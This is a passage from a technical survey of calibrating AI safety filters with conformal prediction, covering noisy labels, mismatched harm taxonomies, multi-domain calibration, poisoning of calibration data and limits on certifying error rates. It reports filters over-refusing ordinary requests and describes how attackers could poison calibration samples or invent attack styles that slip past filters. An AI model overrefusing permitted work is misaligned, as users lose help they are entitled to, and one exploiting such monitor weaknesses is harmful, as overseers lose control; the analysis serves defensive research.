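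Labels from language models are cheaper than human labels but no more certain. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and people was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, label 1.25 million comments on news articles. Kappa between Haiku's labels and the reference labels was 0.25. The published rates imply that nearly four in five comments Haiku flagged were not toxic according to the reference labels.

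Wrong labels in the calibration sample can make the filter too strict or too lenient. Suppose that 5 of 100 requests labelled "weapons" are really harmless, and the guard model correctly gives "weapons" almost no probability on them. At a 5% error rate, these five requests lower the cutoff almost to zero, just as five real weapons requests that the model confidently missed would. Coverage of real weapons requests is then very high, but rule A refuses almost everything.

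The opposite mistake, labeling harmful requests as benign, hides misses. Suppose that annotators label 10 subtle requests out of 100 harmful weapons requests as "benign", and the guard model makes the same mistake. A cutoff based on the other 90 misses about 5% of those. In live traffic, the filter also misses the subtle requests, so its true miss rate is about 14.5%, while every test against the annotators' labels shows about 5%.

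If annotators are evenly split on some kind of request, a high coverage target puts both labels into the set. A reviewer then needs a policy to settle the case, as with a "controversial" verdict from Qwen3Guard. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends scoring a classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results, instead of merging the raters' labels. An operator could report coverage in the same way, which would show how much it depends on which rater's labels are used.

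The question annotators were asked also matters. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven models. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", only 509 (8.5%) got a harmful response from any model, and only 18 got one from all seven. A filter calibrated on prompt labels will refuse many requests that the model behind it would have handled safely, and all of these refusals will count as correct under those labels.

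### Categories that overlap or don't exist

A filter that outputs harm categories also depends on how those categories are defined. In *Shieldstral* (2026), the training and test taxonomies were designed independently. Ten of the 12 broad test classes had a loose counterpart in training, but none of the narrowest categories matched one to one. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry group, as a partial standard that many organisations still depart from. Benchmarks also differ on what counts as benign. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), some accept borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will respond safely. Operators therefore can't simply combine public datasets to reach the minimum number of examples per category.

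Some categories are hard to tell apart however a model is trained. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) found that models from four families, differing a hundredfold in size, failed on a category for harmful advice, mostly labelling such requests "safe" or "illicit acts". They also confused violent and nonviolent crime in both directions. Under rule A, confusing two kinds of crime makes no difference, but when models confuse harmful advice with "safe", the filter needs mixed sets and therefore refuses ordinary requests for advice.

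A harm may also have no category. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories in 17 taxonomies and related frameworks. They found none for a child who mentions that someone is hurting them. The frameworks list child abuse as content that a model must not produce or a user must not ask for. Egal and Taskin then sent five invented disclosures to six chat services. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

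A coverage guarantee doesn't help here, because an annotator has to label the child's message "benign" or put it in a category that doesn't fit, and the filter counts as correct if it does the same. Adding a category for such messages would create other problems. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary remarks. Even a correct flag would do harm if it led to a refusal, as it does under rule A, and telling a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the abuser. A set-valued filter could include the new label, but the operator would need a separate response for it.

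### Sets that hold across several domains

One defence against new kinds of traffic is to calibrate on several existing kinds at once. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, aim for at least 90% recall on every label in every domain. A domain might be one hospital patient or one region; for a harm filter, it could be a language or a style of attack. Their simpler method calculates a cutoff for each label in each training domain and uses the lowest. The other, SET-COVER, trains the classifier to keep the sets small while meeting the recall target in every training domain.

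Each cell below gives the share of new domains in which every label reached 90% recall, followed by the typical average set size:

| Images | Single label | Lowest cutoff | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans (2 labels) | 63% / 1.00 | 93% / 1.79 | 71% / 1.05 |
| Satellite images (3 labels) | 8% / 1.00 | 43% / 1.17 | 72% / 1.10 |
| Wild animals (3 labels) | 71% / 1.00 | 86% / 2.00 | 82% / 1.01 |

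This directly compares sets with single labels on unfamiliar data, and the sets did better in every case. On satellite images, the gain was large and the sets hardly grew. But on tumour scans, about four in five sets contained both labels at the lowest cutoff. If the labels were "benign" and "harmful", rule C would escalate every set that contained both.

The theory behind SET-COVER assumes that new domains are random draws from the same population as the training domains. An attack style that someone invents to beat the filter violates this assumption. The theory also covers only linear classifiers and data with a particular normal distribution. Tsibulsky and colleagues show that, without restrictions on the domains, success on the training domains need not carry over to new ones, however many training domains there are.

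### Sets that resist poisoned data

Operators who recalibrate on user reports or appeals give attackers a way to tamper with the calibration sample. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) limits the damage by splitting the sample into parts. Each part produces its own threshold and label set, and the final set keeps the labels that appear in enough of these sets. One added, deleted or relabelled example affects only one part, so an attacker has to corrupt several parts to change the result. To protect the training data, the method also splits that data, trains a separate classifier on each part and counts the classifiers' votes.

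One test used photographs with ten possible labels and a 90% coverage target. With 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts, the sets averaged 0.94 labels, so at least 6% were empty. More than 93% of the sets were guaranteed not to lose a label even if an attacker had corrupted four of the calibration images. Protecting against corrupted training data was harder. With 100 classifiers, the sets grew to an average of 3.18 labels, and only about a third were guaranteed to keep all their labels if four training examples were corrupted.

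Each part must meet the minimum sample size by itself. For a 1% error rate in each of twelve harm categories, 22 parts would need at least 26,136 labelled harmful requests, compared with 1,188 for the ordinary method. The certificates protect against only a fixed number of corrupted examples, which annotators who apply the wrong standard throughout can easily exceed.

### When no threshold can be certified

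Sometimes no calibration method can meet the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a model that either answers or abstains, with a limit α on the error rate among its answers. If the model would be wrong on a share μ of all inputs, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. With 40 errors in 100 inputs and a 10% limit, that is a third, even if every abstention removes an error. DistilBERT's top label was wrong for 41% of the rewritten WildGuardMix prompts, so a filter that had to name the right category would need to abstain on about 34%. A filter that only answers or refuses can ignore confusions between two kinds of harm, which lowers μ.

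Kotte's classification tests used exam questions and small to medium-sized language models. Five of the models were wrong 42% of the time on average, so limiting errors to 10% of answered questions required abstaining on at least 36% of all questions. Even with a 30% limit, the best method could certify only 11% of the combinations of model, dataset and confidence score.

Kotte also moved thresholds from one dataset to another without recalibration. Errors exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases, both with a fixed threshold and with adaptive conformal inference at seven step sizes. The tests covered question answering and extracting names from text. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, so the limit was unrealistic without heavy abstention. When the data changed gradually, adaptive conformal inference reduced violations from 15 in 25 to 1 in 25.

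A limit on errors among answered requests, like marginal coverage, is too weak for a harm filter when harm is rare. But if an attack raises the harmful share of traffic from 2% to 30%, a filter with a 5% limit must hold back at least 26% of requests. The operator can calculate this minimum before calibration.

A monitor that received the true label for every input, including those on which the model abstained, kept the error rate within the limit in all 16 transfers. It abstained whenever it could not certify the error rate. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee staying within the limit under arbitrary change if only answered inputs are labelled. Most harm filters, in contrast, get labels for refused and escalated requests but not for answered ones. Without random audits, their operators cannot tell a period in which attacks get through from a period without attacks.
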